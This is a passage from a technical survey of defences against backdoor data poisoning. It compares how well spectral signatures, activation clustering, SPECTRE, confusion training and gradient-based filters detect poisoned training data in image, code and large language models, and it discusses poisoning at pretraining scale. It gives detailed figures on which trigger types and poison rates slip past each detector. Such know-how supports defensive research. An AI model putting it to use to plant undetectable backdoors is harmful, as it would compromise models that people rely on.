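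The test used ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In each pair, the target class had 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, so 11% were poisoned. The detector was given the target class, which made its task easier, and it flagged the 135 highest-scoring images. In eight of the ten pairs, none of the 135 was poisoned. In the other two, the detector caught 55 and 8 of the 100 poisoned images.

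Flagging 135 of the 900 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned images per pair, or 150 in all. Spectral signatures caught 63. Most of the poisoned images must therefore have been closer to the middle of the class, along the direction of greatest variance, than many clean images were.

Detection was harder in this experiment because Saha and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network, which is common practice when data are limited. Tran and colleagues expect training to amplify the trigger in the network's representation, but that couldn't happen here because the layers that produce the representation were fixed. The result is a warning for anyone who adapts a downloaded model this way, but it is weaker evidence about networks trained from scratch.

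Both detectors can catch poisoned samples that have correct labels, but their success varies by attack. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested them on two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. When the trigger was a wave pattern, spectral signatures caught 99.0% of the poison and activation clustering caught 99.5%. When the trigger was a patch, spectral signatures caught 58.7% and activation clustering caught none. Both detectors did worse against two attacks from *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), which were designed to stop poisoned and clean samples from separating in the model's latent space. Spectral signatures caught only 13.3% and 10.0% of the poison in these attacks, and activation clustering caught none.

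### Too little poison

In their work on latent separability, Qi and colleagues also ran six ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned images, or about 3% of the target class. At that rate, the rough k-means calculation suggests that activation clustering puts the poison in its own cluster only if the gap between poisoned and clean activations is at least about 4.7 standard deviations.

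Activation clustering caught all the poison when the trigger was a small patch. It caught none when the trigger was a faint picture laid over the image or when it differed from image to image. In the other three attacks it caught about a third on average. These figures are averages over three runs, so 33.3% probably means it caught everything in one run and nothing in the other two. All-or-nothing results are to be expected because the method accepts or rejects whole clusters.

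Spectral signatures caught between 53.8% and 98.0% of the poison in the same six attacks. SPECTRE, which whitens the representations first, caught at least 96.4% in every one. The poison was therefore separable from the clean data, and the two older methods missed much of it because there was too little for them to detect reliably.

The poison a detector misses can be enough to create a backdoor. When the trigger varied from image to image in one of these attacks, spectral signatures removed 87.8% of the poison, leaving about 18 poisoned images on average, but the attack still succeeded 72.4% of the time after retraining. In another attack, spectral signatures removed only 63.5% of the poison, but attack success fell to 1.1%. A defender can't judge the remaining danger from the fraction removed, because attacks differ in how much poison they need.

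The failed assumption is harder to identify in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (Hammoud and Ghanem, 2021). The attack changed the whole image in a way people can't see, and it poisoned 0.4% of the training set. If the data were CIFAR-10, as the ten classes suggest, that is 200 images, or about 4% of the target class. On three networks, spectral signatures caught 6%, 45% and 33% of the poison while flagging 6.3–7.3% of the clean images. On the first network, the method did no better than flagging images at random.

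Activation clustering gave no useful warning either. With 0.4% of the training set poisoned, the poisoned class had a silhouette score of 0.321 on one network, while the clean classes ranged from 0.311 to 0.357. On another network, the poisoned class had the lowest score of all ten classes. The result was similar on a third network with 1% poison, so the small amount of poison may not be the only reason for the failure. The threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 that Chen and colleagues suggest would have flagged all ten classes as poisoned.

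However, Hammoud and Ghanem compressed the representations to two or three principal components, while Chen and colleagues used ten independent components. Silhouette scores tend to be higher in fewer dimensions, and the discarded directions may have contained the difference between poisoned and clean images. Hammoud and Ghanem's test is therefore weaker evidence against activation clustering than against spectral signatures.

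### Too much poison, and the defender's guess

Both detectors can also fail when much of a class is poisoned. In Tamang's experiment, activation clustering's size test failed, and the method flagged nothing when half the target class was poisoned. Spectral signatures fail at ε = 0.5 because the class mean is halfway between the centres of the clean and poisoned groups, so the outlier score doesn't separate them. Above that, clean examples tend to score higher, and removing the highest-scoring examples raises the poisoned share. An attacker would need to control half a class to cause these failures, which is easier in a small class than in a large one.

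Spectral signatures can also fail if the defender sets the upper limit on the number of poisoned images too low. If a defender assumes at most 100 when there are 500, the defender removes 150 images from the target class, so at least 350 poisoned ones remain even if the ranking is perfect. Most of the attacks that Tran and colleagues tried worked well with 250 poisoned images. A higher limit avoids this mistake, but the defender then discards more clean images.

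Both methods examine one class at a time, so they don't work on unlabelled data, such as the raw text used to train language models.

### SCAn and confusion training

SCAn, which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses a small set of trusted, correctly labelled examples to estimate how representations normally vary within a class. It then tests whether each class in the suspect data fits better as one group or as a mixture of two. Unlike k-means, SCAn can therefore leave a class undivided, but it still requires the representations of poisoned and clean examples to be separated.

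Qi and colleagues argue that earlier detectors fail to use the defender's main advantage, which is control over training. In confusion training, the method they propose, the defender trains a model solely to expose the poison, even if that model is useless for anything else. The method therefore doesn't depend on a gap between poisoned and clean data appearing on its own.

The defender starts with a model trained normally on the suspect data, along with a small set of images known to contain no trigger. In each further training step, the defender combines a batch of suspect images with a batch of trusted images that have deliberately wrong labels. The loss is

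$$\frac{L_{\text{suspect}} + w\,L_{\text{confusion}}}{1+w}$$

where *L*<sub>suspect</sub> is the loss on the suspect images with their given labels, *L*<sub>confusion</sub> is the loss on the mislabelled trusted images, and *w* is a weight greater than 1. The defender chooses new wrong labels at every step, so the model can't memorise them.

The model might learn in one step that a stop sign is a warning sign and in the next that it is a speed-limit sign, so it gradually loses the ability to read signs. But none of the trusted images contains the attacker's sticker, so the model still associates the sticker with "speed limit".

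The defender then runs all the suspect images through the confused model. The model gets most clean stop signs wrong, but it still classifies a stickered stop sign as "speed limit", the label the attacker gave it. The defender flags every image whose label matches the model's prediction. A model that guessed at random among ten classes would match about 10% of the clean labels. To push the match rate below that level, the defender never picks an image's true label when assigning the wrong labels used to confuse the model.

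The defender repeats the process several times, dropping the images with the highest loss from the confusion step after each round. Most of these images are clean, so poison makes up a larger share of the remaining images and the model learns the trigger better in the next round.

The trusted images don't need labels, because the original model can label them well enough. Qi and colleagues used 2,000 trusted images for CIFAR-10. They suggest that defenders could take and label such photographs themselves.

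### Several detectors on the same attacks

Qi and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. The table gives each detector's true positive rate (the percentage of poisoned images it flagged), followed by its false positive rate (the percentage of clean images it flagged). Figures are averages over three runs.

| Data and trigger | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
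|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no poison | – / 15.0 | – / 3.5 | – / 2.4 | – / 7.5 | – / 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 100 / 4.2 | 100 / 2.5 | 100 / 1.5 | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, faint overlay | 91.8 / 4.2 | 65.6 / 3.6 | 93.1 / 0 | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label patch | 58.7 / 4.3 | 0 / 5.6 | 100 / 1.9 | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, slight warping | 87.2 / 48.0 | 94.8 / 3.8 | 87.7 / 0 | 88.7 / 22.7 | 96.5 / 0.3 |
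| GTSRB, no poison | – / 39.1 | – / 7.1 | – / 2.1 | – / 3.1 | – / 3.3 |
| GTSRB, small patch | 98.0 / 38.3 | 97.0 / 7.1 | 99.0 / 0.9 | 98.4 / 7.1 | 100 / 0 |
| GTSRB, faint overlay | 93.7 / 38.4 | 95.6 / 8.9 | 95.5 / 2.3 | 98.7 / 8.1 | 100 / 0.4 |
| GTSRB, slight warping | 54.0 / 49.7 | 0 / 3.3 | 93.1 / 1.6 | 0 / 10.2 | 99.6 / 0.6 |

The full comparison covers 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 9 on GTSRB. Qi and colleagues count a detector as successful if it flags more than 80% of the poisoned samples.

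| Detector | Successes on CIFAR-10 | Successes on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 5 of 11 | 5 of 9 |
| Activation clustering | 4 of 11 | 6 of 9 |
| SCAn | 8 of 11 | 5 of 9 |
| SPECTRE | 10 of 11 | 4 of 9 |
| Confusion training | 11 of 11 | 9 of 9 |

SPECTRE was nearly perfect on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which Hayase and colleagues had developed it, but caught none of the poison in four of the nine attacks on traffic signs. Qi and colleagues attribute this difference to the distance between the representations of poisoned and clean images, which varies between datasets.

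The 80% criterion also makes the detectors look more effective than they are. With the faint overlay on GTSRB, spectral signatures flagged 93.7% of the poison, but the attack still succeeded 72.9% of the time after retraining. SCAn flagged 95.5%, and the attack succeeded 37.0% of the time. After confusion training, the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time.

Confusion training flagged at least 94.2% of the poison in all 20 cases, including the attacks aimed at latent separability, with a false positive rate of at most 3.5%. However, its inventors ran the comparison, and only SCAn among the older detectors had similar help from trusted data.

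With only 250 trusted images, confusion training's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose as high as 21.4%, and its lowest true positive rate fell to 84.3%. Of the four networks tested, it was stable with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which the researchers found harder to train in this way. A defender can still use a suitable network for detection and then train a different one on the cleaned data.

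### What false alarms cost

Spectral signatures produce false alarms by design, because the defender removes the same number of images from every class. Suppose an attacker has added 250 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 class, and the defender has guessed the number correctly. The defender removes 1.5 × 250 = 375 images from each of the ten classes:

$$10 \times 375 = 3{,}750$$

Even if the ranking is perfect, only 250 of the 3,750 removed images are poisoned, or one in 15. At least 3,500 clean images are therefore lost, which is 7% of the clean data. If there was no attack, all 3,750 removals are mistakes.

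The number of poisoned images cancels out of the success rate. If the defender guesses the amount of poison correctly and the data have *c* classes, the highest possible fraction of correct removals is

$$\frac{1}{1.5\,c}$$

At most 6.7% of the images removed from CIFAR-10 would be poisoned, and at most 0.07% of those removed from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A defender protecting ImageNet against 100 poisoned images in an unknown class would have to remove 150,000 images, of which at most 100 would be poisoned.

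The benchmark figures fit this calculation. With 150 poisoned images, the rule removes 2,250 images from CIFAR-10. If it catches all the poison, it also removes 2,100 of the 49,850 clean images, or 4.2%, which is the rate Qi and colleagues report for the small patch. Guarding against 500 poisoned images would produce the 15.0% rate on unpoisoned data. The rate for warping is much higher, presumably because that attack needed more poison and the rule removes more images when the defender expects more poison.

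Even detectors with low false positive rates flag many clean images, because clean images far outnumber poisoned ones. The following estimates are for the small patch on CIFAR-10, assuming 150 poisoned images.

| Detector | Clean images flagged | Poisoned share of flagged images |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | about 2,100 | 7% |
| Activation clustering | about 1,250 | 11% |
| SPECTRE | about 1,000 | 13% |
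| SCAn | about 750 | 17% |
| Confusion training | about 500 | 23% |

These percentages matter most if the defender plans to do more than delete the flagged images. A person who checks those images will find mostly clean ones, even with the best detector in the comparison. If the data came from crowdworkers, a flag on one image is poor grounds for accusing the worker who supplied it. Many flags on one worker's images would be better evidence, as would a visible sticker in all of them.

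If the defender only deletes images, false alarms lower the model's accuracy. Tran and colleagues found almost no loss on CIFAR-10, but Qi and colleagues found a larger one. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 91.3% after spectral signatures removed 15% of the images. In the warping attack, where the method removed nearly half the clean images, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.4%.

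Activation clustering removed only 3.5% of the unpoisoned images, but accuracy fell almost as far, to 91.6%. A likely reason is that its false alarms come in whole clusters. On CIFAR-10, 3.5% is 1,750 images, or 35% of one class if they all came from it. Losing a third of one class may well do more harm than losing the same number of images spread across all the classes.

Qi and colleagues suggest that false alarms may be tolerable when there is plenty of data. With 250 trusted images, confusion training sometimes discarded more than 20% of CIFAR-10, yet models trained on the rest were more than 91% accurate. But average accuracy can hide losses on unusual inputs. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that many of the features a model needs to work on new data occur in only a few training examples. Methods that remove outliers are likely to discard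 some of those examples first. A road-sign model might lose its few photographs of snow-covered stop signs, and this would barely lower its score on an ordinary accuracy test with few such photographs.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A model can have trigger-like behaviour even after every poisoned example is removed from its training data. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 downloaded models that had been trained normally on clean data. They searched for fixed changes to the input that would make a model misclassify most images or texts, and found 315, with at least one in every model.

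A patch covering 0.9% of the image made one ImageNet model assign almost 94% of validation images to the same class. Tao and colleagues call such weaknesses natural backdoors, because an attacker who finds one can use it much like a planted backdoor.

The weaknesses seem to come mainly from the data. Tao and colleagues searched for patterns that worked on three CIFAR-10 models, then tried them on other models with different designs. Most of the patterns succeeded more than 70% of the time, presumably because the models had learned the same superficial clues from the same photographs.

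Activation clustering has nothing to separate when none of the training images is poisoned. Tao and colleagues instead tested it on validation images, mixing ones that carried a natural trigger with clean ones to see whether they could detect the mixture from its silhouette score. The scores of mixed and purely clean sets overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than mixed ones. Chen and colleagues designed the method for training data, so this doesn't contradict their results. But it suggests that natural triggers work through features the model also uses for ordinary images, which leaves no separate cluster to find.

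Further training can weaken these triggers. In one CIFAR-10 model, Tao and colleagues generated patch triggers during training and taught the model to resist them. This reduced the success rate of patches from 95.0% to 26.9% and the model's accuracy from 93.1% to 91.0%. A trigger that mixed in half of another image still worked every time after the same training.

### Can a backdoor be told from a natural feature?

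Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary feature of the data without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

To illustrate this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A model trained on these pictures learned to associate hats with cats, so adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to classify it as a cat. This is a clean-label backdoor attack. But cats in hats could also appear in an unpoisoned dataset, perhaps because many people photograph their pets at parties. The training data could be the same in both cases, and then no algorithm could distinguish them using only the data.

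An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model classify it as a tennis ball. They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models. A detector that flagged every feature that can change a prediction this way would also have to flag genuine pictures of tennis balls and antlers.

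This challenges the idea of treating poison as outliers. Robust statistics can identify outliers because it assumes something about the clean data, such as bounded variance or a normal distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs, so spectral signatures and activation clustering rely on latent separability instead.

Khaddaj and colleagues describe how the different assumptions behind other defences can fail. Some defences assume that the trigger is small, which is false if the trigger is a hat. Others assume that training on poison doesn't help a model classify clean examples, but a clean-label attack can use examples that do help. A third group assumes that common features are enough to classify the data well, and guarantees on that basis that changing a limited number of training examples can't alter a prediction. But accurate models also need to learn from rare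 examples, so they can have this guarantee only against small amounts of poison.

The argument is strongest against claims that a detector works on every possible attack. It matters less when the defender knows something beyond the data. A person can spot wrong labels, and a record of who supplied each picture may show that all the hats came from one account. A defender who relies on such knowledge is still making an assumption, though often a safe one.

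Khaddaj and colleagues respond to their own objection by proposing a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether it contains a hat. To measure a feature's strength, they train models on many random subsets of the data. Let *G*(*k*) be the average output on examples that have the feature, for models whose training data included exactly *k* other such examples. The output might be the probability that the model gives to the example's label. The strength at *k* is then the effect of adding one more:

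$$s(k) = G(k+1) - G(k)$$

One more picture of a rare dog breed can noticeably improve a model's ability to recognise that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Grass is a weak feature because another picture containing it changes very little.

This definition ties strength to the success of the attack. Adding up the strengths from the first poisoned example to the last gives the total effect of the poison:

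$$s(0) + s(1) + \dots + s(p-1) = G(p) - G(0)$$

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples. If 100 of them raise the average probability of the target label from 5% to 95%, each contributes 0.9 percentage points on average. An attacker who wants a reliable backdoor from few poisoned examples therefore has to use a strong feature. A weaker trigger might escape detection, but it would need more poisoned examples or succeed less often.

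In one demonstration, Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave those images the same label and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Few defenders could train that many models, so the researchers' detector uses a more efficient approximation. It looks for the examples that share the strongest feature and removes them. The researchers report that it works against a range of standard attacks.

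A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, which might be a rare dog breed. A defender who always removes the examples with the strongest feature will then delete useful data. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a natural feature stronger than the attacker's trigger would itself make a better trigger, so there is no basis for a detector to single out the attacker's. That is a fair answer for a detector that measures features only by their effect on the model. It doesn't help a defender who wants to keep the rare breed and remove the poisoned examples, because that requires knowing which feature belongs in the data.

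## Do these methods work on language and code models?

Nearly all tests of these methods so far have used classifiers, which pick one label from a short list. A language model instead writes its output one token at a time. A backdoor might make it add a malicious link to its answers, or describe dangerous code as safe, whenever the prompt contains the trigger.

### What changes when the output is text

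Activation clustering and spectral signatures both examine one class at a time. The film reviews in the 2018 test were labelled with two classes, but a dataset of questions and free-form answers has no class labels.

A defender can get around this by treating the whole dataset as one class. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a paper on attacks on the search component of AI agents, adapts both detectors this way. Its version of activation clustering reduces the representations of all search queries to at most 50 principal components, splits them into two clusters with k-means and treats the smaller cluster as suspicious.

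Pooling the data makes poison harder to find because it lowers the poisoned fraction, ε. Pooling ten classes of equal size cuts ε about tenfold, and the spectral condition then requires a gap about 3.2 times as wide. The clean data are also likely to vary more when they cover every topic, which widens the required gap further.

The defender also has to decide which representation to use. A language model produces a vector at every layer for every token. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so a text of 100 tokens gives 3,200 vectors, and the trigger may leave a clear trace in only some of them. In a case study on a chat model with a backdoor, *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the vectors from all the layers at the position where the model begins its reply and joins them into one. The paper presents the case study as an illustration of how hard activation-based detection can be.

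Another obstacle is that both detectors require the defender to train twice. Wu, Cheng and colleagues consider this impractical for large language models in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024).

### Spectral signatures on code models

Researchers have tested spectral signatures most thoroughly on code models, whose training data come largely from public repositories. The usual version comes from Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, who expected poison in code to spread over several directions. They scored examples along the top *k* singular vectors instead of only the first, and got better results with *k* = 10 or more.

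*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested this version on two tasks, summarising a function in words and predicting its name. Some of the triggers were dead code, which has no effect on what a program does. The table shows the share of poisoned examples that spectral signatures caught.

| Trigger | Caught, summaries | Caught, function names |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (the same dead code every time) | 94.71% | 89.45% |
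| Grammatical (dead code that varies at random) | 94.97% | 74.51% |
| Adaptive (suited to each function) | 1.42% | 29.81% |

Activation clustering didn't separate poisoned examples from clean ones well for any of the three triggers. Three participants who searched by hand found only 4.45% of the poisoned examples with the adaptive trigger, compared with at least 88% for the other two triggers.

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested whether better settings would help. They used the same three kinds of trigger and poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of a set of Python functions. Every poisoned function had the same false summary, "This function is load from the disk safely." Without a defence, all nine attacks succeeded 100% of the time, and the summaries of clean code were about as good as before.

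The study varied three settings of the defence, using seven values of *k* from 1 to 50, representations from CodeBERT or CodeT5 (two widely used code models), and removal of 10% or 15% of the data. This gave 28 combinations for each attack, or 252 in all, and took 1,260 hours of GPU time. The table compares the usual setting, with *k* = 10 and removal of 1.5 times the poisoned share, with the best setting found for each attack.

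| Trigger | Poisoned share of the dataset | Attack success, usual setting | Attack success, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

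Le and colleagues count six attacks for which the usual setting was not the best, with an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points. In the table, attack success differs between the usual and best settings for only five attacks, and the average improvement for those five is 50 points. The improvement is large either way, but they found the best settings by measuring attack success, which a real defender can't do.

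The number of singular vectors, *k*, mattered most when poison was scarce. With 1% poison, the attacks succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when *k* was 3 or less, and 10.8% of the time when it was 10 or more. This fits the theory, since the direction of scarce poison ranks low among the singular vectors and a defender who looks only at the first few will miss it. However, getting these good results meant removing at least 10% of the data to get rid of 1% poison, so at least nine in ten of the removed examples were clean.

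Le and colleagues found that a small *k* worked better than a large one when more of the data was poisoned, but the evidence is weak. At 5% poison, average attack success was 75.9% with a small *k* and 82.2% with a large one, each with a margin of error of more than 10 points. At 10% poison, the difference was only 1.5 points.

Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered average attack success from 78.4% to 67.3%. CodeBERT's representations worked better against fixed and grammatical triggers, and CodeT5's worked better against adaptive ones, but most of these differences were within the margins of error.

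### What Le and colleagues recommend

They advise defenders to estimate the amount of poison first, then choose a large *k* for a little poison and a small *k* for a lot. Defenders can do this by training a model on part of the suspect dataset and testing it on the rest. Poisoned functions all have the same summary, which the model easily gets right, so a lot of poison raises the test score. In their experiments, the clean model scored 17.69 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a text matches a reference. With 10% poison in both the training and test data, the score rose to about 26. With 1% poison it was between 17.4 and 19.5, which a defender could mistake for a normal score. When the score looks normal, they suggest assuming there is little poison.

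Le and colleagues also recommend comparing settings by the clean share of the remaining data, which avoids retraining each time. They found that this share was a better guide to attack success than recall, which researchers often use, with a rank correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.31. One reason is that recall ignores how much poison there was to begin with. Missing 10% of a large amount can leave more poison than missing 20% of a small amount. But both measures require knowing which examples are poisoned, so they are useful to researchers who plant the poison themselves but not to defenders choosing a setting.

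A model can still learn the backdoor from a dataset that is almost clean. Le and colleagues ran a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, with 1% of the data poisoned. After filtering with *k* = 50, less than 0.1% of the remaining data was poisoned, yet the fixed trigger still worked every time. The grammatical trigger worked 50% of the time and the adaptive one 12.5%, compared with 100% and 25% at *k* = 10. These success rates are all multiples of one eighth, so they may come from only a handful of test cases.

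The results conflict with those of Yang and colleagues. In the 2023 tests, spectral signatures caught almost none of the adaptive poison in the summarisation task. In the later tests, the best setting for 5% adaptive poison left 0.33% in the remaining data, which means it removed about 94% of the poison. Le and colleagues argue that adaptive triggers are less dangerous than they seemed, because models learn them less easily from leftover poison. The adaptive attack failed completely with 0.33% left, while the fixed trigger worked 28% of the time with only 0.17% left. This may explain why fixed triggers still work after filtering, but it doesn't explain why the detector found so much more of the adaptive poison than in 2023.

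### Poison in code without a trigger

An attacker may not need a trigger to make a code model write insecure programs. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, replaced secure code in the training data with insecure code that did the same job, and left the descriptions unchanged. This is targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, and it lacks the distinctive pattern that activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on.

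Improta trained three models on 1,200 examples, up to 20% of them poisoned. The best F1 scores were 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering, both at 20% poison. Flagging every example at that share would score 0.33. On clean data, activation clustering flagged between 1% and 61% of the examples, depending on the model and the clustering method.

Semgrep, which searches code for known security flaws without using a trained model, did better, with an F1 score of 0.70 at 20% poison. It flagged 91 of the 1,200 examples in clean data. Improta didn't measure how often the poisoned models wrote insecure code, so the models may not have learned the poison well enough for it to show in their representations.

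### Filtering data for language models

Companies often fine-tune a language model by training it further on a smaller dataset, such as questions with good answers. CUBE, a 2022 method, filters such data similarly to activation clustering. It collects a hidden-layer representation of each example and groups these representations with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions and doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance.

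Wu and colleagues tested CUBE on Llama-2-7B, with 10% of a question-answering dataset poisoned. The backdoor made the model add a malicious link to its normal answer. Three attacks that had succeeded at least 95% of the time stopped working entirely after filtering, but accuracy on clean questions fell by 3 to 3.6 percentage points. In plots of the representations, the clean examples formed two distant clusters, and so did the poisoned ones. Latent separability held only in part, since the largest gaps were not always between clean and poisoned examples.

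GraCeFul clusters gradients instead. It computes each example's gradient for the model's output layer, compresses it, splits the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one. The defender can do this before any fine-tuning, so the model only has to be fine-tuned once.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compared both methods with their own, which uses gradients but no clustering. They arrange an example's output-layer gradient as a matrix, compute its 16 largest singular values σ₁ to σ₁₆, and measure how evenly these are spread:

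$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_{16}}$$

*H* is near 0 when one singular value dominates and 1 when all 16 are equal. Zhao and colleagues expect higher values for poisoned examples, because the model has to learn both the normal task and the backdoor from them. The method sets a threshold in the valley between the low and high scores, and the defender removes the examples above it. GradSentry examines the spectrum of one example at a time, unlike spectral signatures, which finds the main direction in a whole group of examples.

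The comparison used Llama-2-7B, four question-answering datasets and four attacks, with 10% poison. The last row comes from a separate test on unpoisoned data.

| Measure | CUBE (hidden states) | GraCeFul (gradient clusters) | GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison caught | 98.2–100% | 88.5–100% | 100% |
| F1 score | 31–71% | 94–100% | 70–99.9% |
| Clean data removed when there was no poison (average) | 26.6% | 20.6% | 2.8% |

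CUBE caught nearly all the poison, but its F1 scores imply that between about 45% and 80% of the examples it removed were clean. On one unpoisoned dataset it discarded 43% of the examples. GraCeFul was more precise on poisoned data, but discarded 48% of another unpoisoned dataset. K-means has the same problem with clean classes.

The two clustering methods also did badly when most of the data was poisoned, with average F1 scores of 50% or less. GradSentry caught all the poisoned data at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%, but its results depended on which layer it used. In one test, the output layer gave an F1 score of 99.8%, while the best middle layer gave 18.2% with the automatic threshold.

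GradSentry may have succeeded simply because the poisoned answers were long. The output-layer gradient is a sum with one term for each token the model learns to predict, so a short answer can produce only a few large singular values. If training covers only the answers, as is common in fine-tuning, a two-token answer can't score above 0.25. In every attack, the poisoned answers ended with the same long phrase containing a link, which would raise the score whether or not there was a trigger. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method and tried to disguise the poison, but those answers still contained the link. Backdoors that replace one short answer with another would be a harder test.

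Repeated wording alone can be a sign of poisoning. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) describes clustering answers by the words they contain, without using hidden states. In its examples, the poisoned answers lie close together while the clean ones are scattered.

Other methods use hidden states to check a finished model instead of its training data. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) reports separating contaminated models from clean ones perfectly with only 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, and with no false alarms on harmless fine-tuning. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) addresses the related problem of finding which of a model's tasks an attacker has poisoned. It reports that comparing hidden states before and after fine-tuning worked no better than comparing next-token probabilities, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.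 Neither approach identifies the poisoned examples, so the defender would still need another way to clean the data.

### When 250 documents are enough

All these filtering tests used fine-tuning data that was at least 1% poisoned. The poisoned share can be far smaller in pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked on every size of model with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

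They tested only a few simple behaviours and didn't check whether the backdoors from pretraining would survive the safety training that usually follows. There is also some evidence that larger models need more poison. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), an attack on a fixed dataset needed 3% poison for a model with 7 billion parameters, 5% for one with 13 billion and 10% for one with 30 billion. But if the number of poisoned documents grows more slowly than the dataset, the poisoned share still shrinks.

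This is a serious problem for spectral signatures. If *p* of the *N* documents in a dataset are poisoned, then ε = *p*/*N*, and the spectral condition becomes

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \ge \sigma\sqrt{\frac{6N}{p}}$$

If *p* is fixed, a dataset 100 times as large requires a gap ten times as wide. The table shows the gap for 250 poisoned examples. For the two language models, the share of documents is estimated from the share of tokens.

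| Dataset | Poisoned share | Gap that satisfies the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples | 5% | 11σ |
| Pretraining data, 600 million parameters | 0.0035% | about 410σ |
| Pretraining data, 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% | about 1,900σ |

A smaller gap might do in practice, but the gap at which poison adds enough variance to stand out also grows as 1/√ε.

More data doesn't help the defender either. The finite-sample version of the theorem requires the number of examples, *N*, to be at least on the order of *d* log(*N*)/ε, where *d* is the number of dimensions and ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. This means that there must be on the order of *d* log(*N*) poisoned examples, however large the dataset is. A hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so an attacker who needs only 250 poisoned documents stays well below this threshold.

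Robust whitening, as in SPECTRE, does better in theory. When the poisoned share of the data falls from 5% to 0.00016%, the gap that whitening needs roughly doubles, ignoring the allowance for the spread of the poison, while the gap in the spectral condition grows about 176-fold. But the theorem behind this requires on the order of *d*²/ε³ examples. If the number of poisoned documents is fixed, the required number of examples grows with the cube of the dataset's size, so a larger dataset falls even further short of it.

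A detector wouldn't have to catch every poisoned document. Since 100 documents weren't enough to plant the backdoor, removing 150 of 250 might stop the attack. If the attacker added 1,000, the defender would have to remove at least 900.

If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest dataset contains roughly 155 million documents. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce about 1.5 million false alarms, too many to check by hand. However, deleting 1% of the text might do the model little harm.

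The defender would also have to train a model on all this text before running either detector. A small model might be enough for that first round, since the smallest models in Souly and colleagues' experiments learned the same backdoor from the same number of documents as the larger ones.

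## Why can a federated server not run these methods as they stand?

A company that pretrains a language model has the training text, even if there is too much of it to check. In federated learning, the training data stay with the people who produced them. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) wanted to train models such as next-word predictors on what people type on their phones. That text includes passwords and private messages, so they looked for a way to train on it without copying it to a data centre. According to *Federated Learning in Practice* by Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), Google, Apple and Meta all have such systems in production, and federated learning now scales to millions of devices.

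### One round of federated averaging

The phones are the clients, and a central server coordinates them. In each round of federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues introduced, the server picks a random set of clients and sends them the current joint model. Each client trains this model on its own data, usually for a few passes, and returns the result. The client update is the difference between the model the client ends up with and the one it received. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the joint model:

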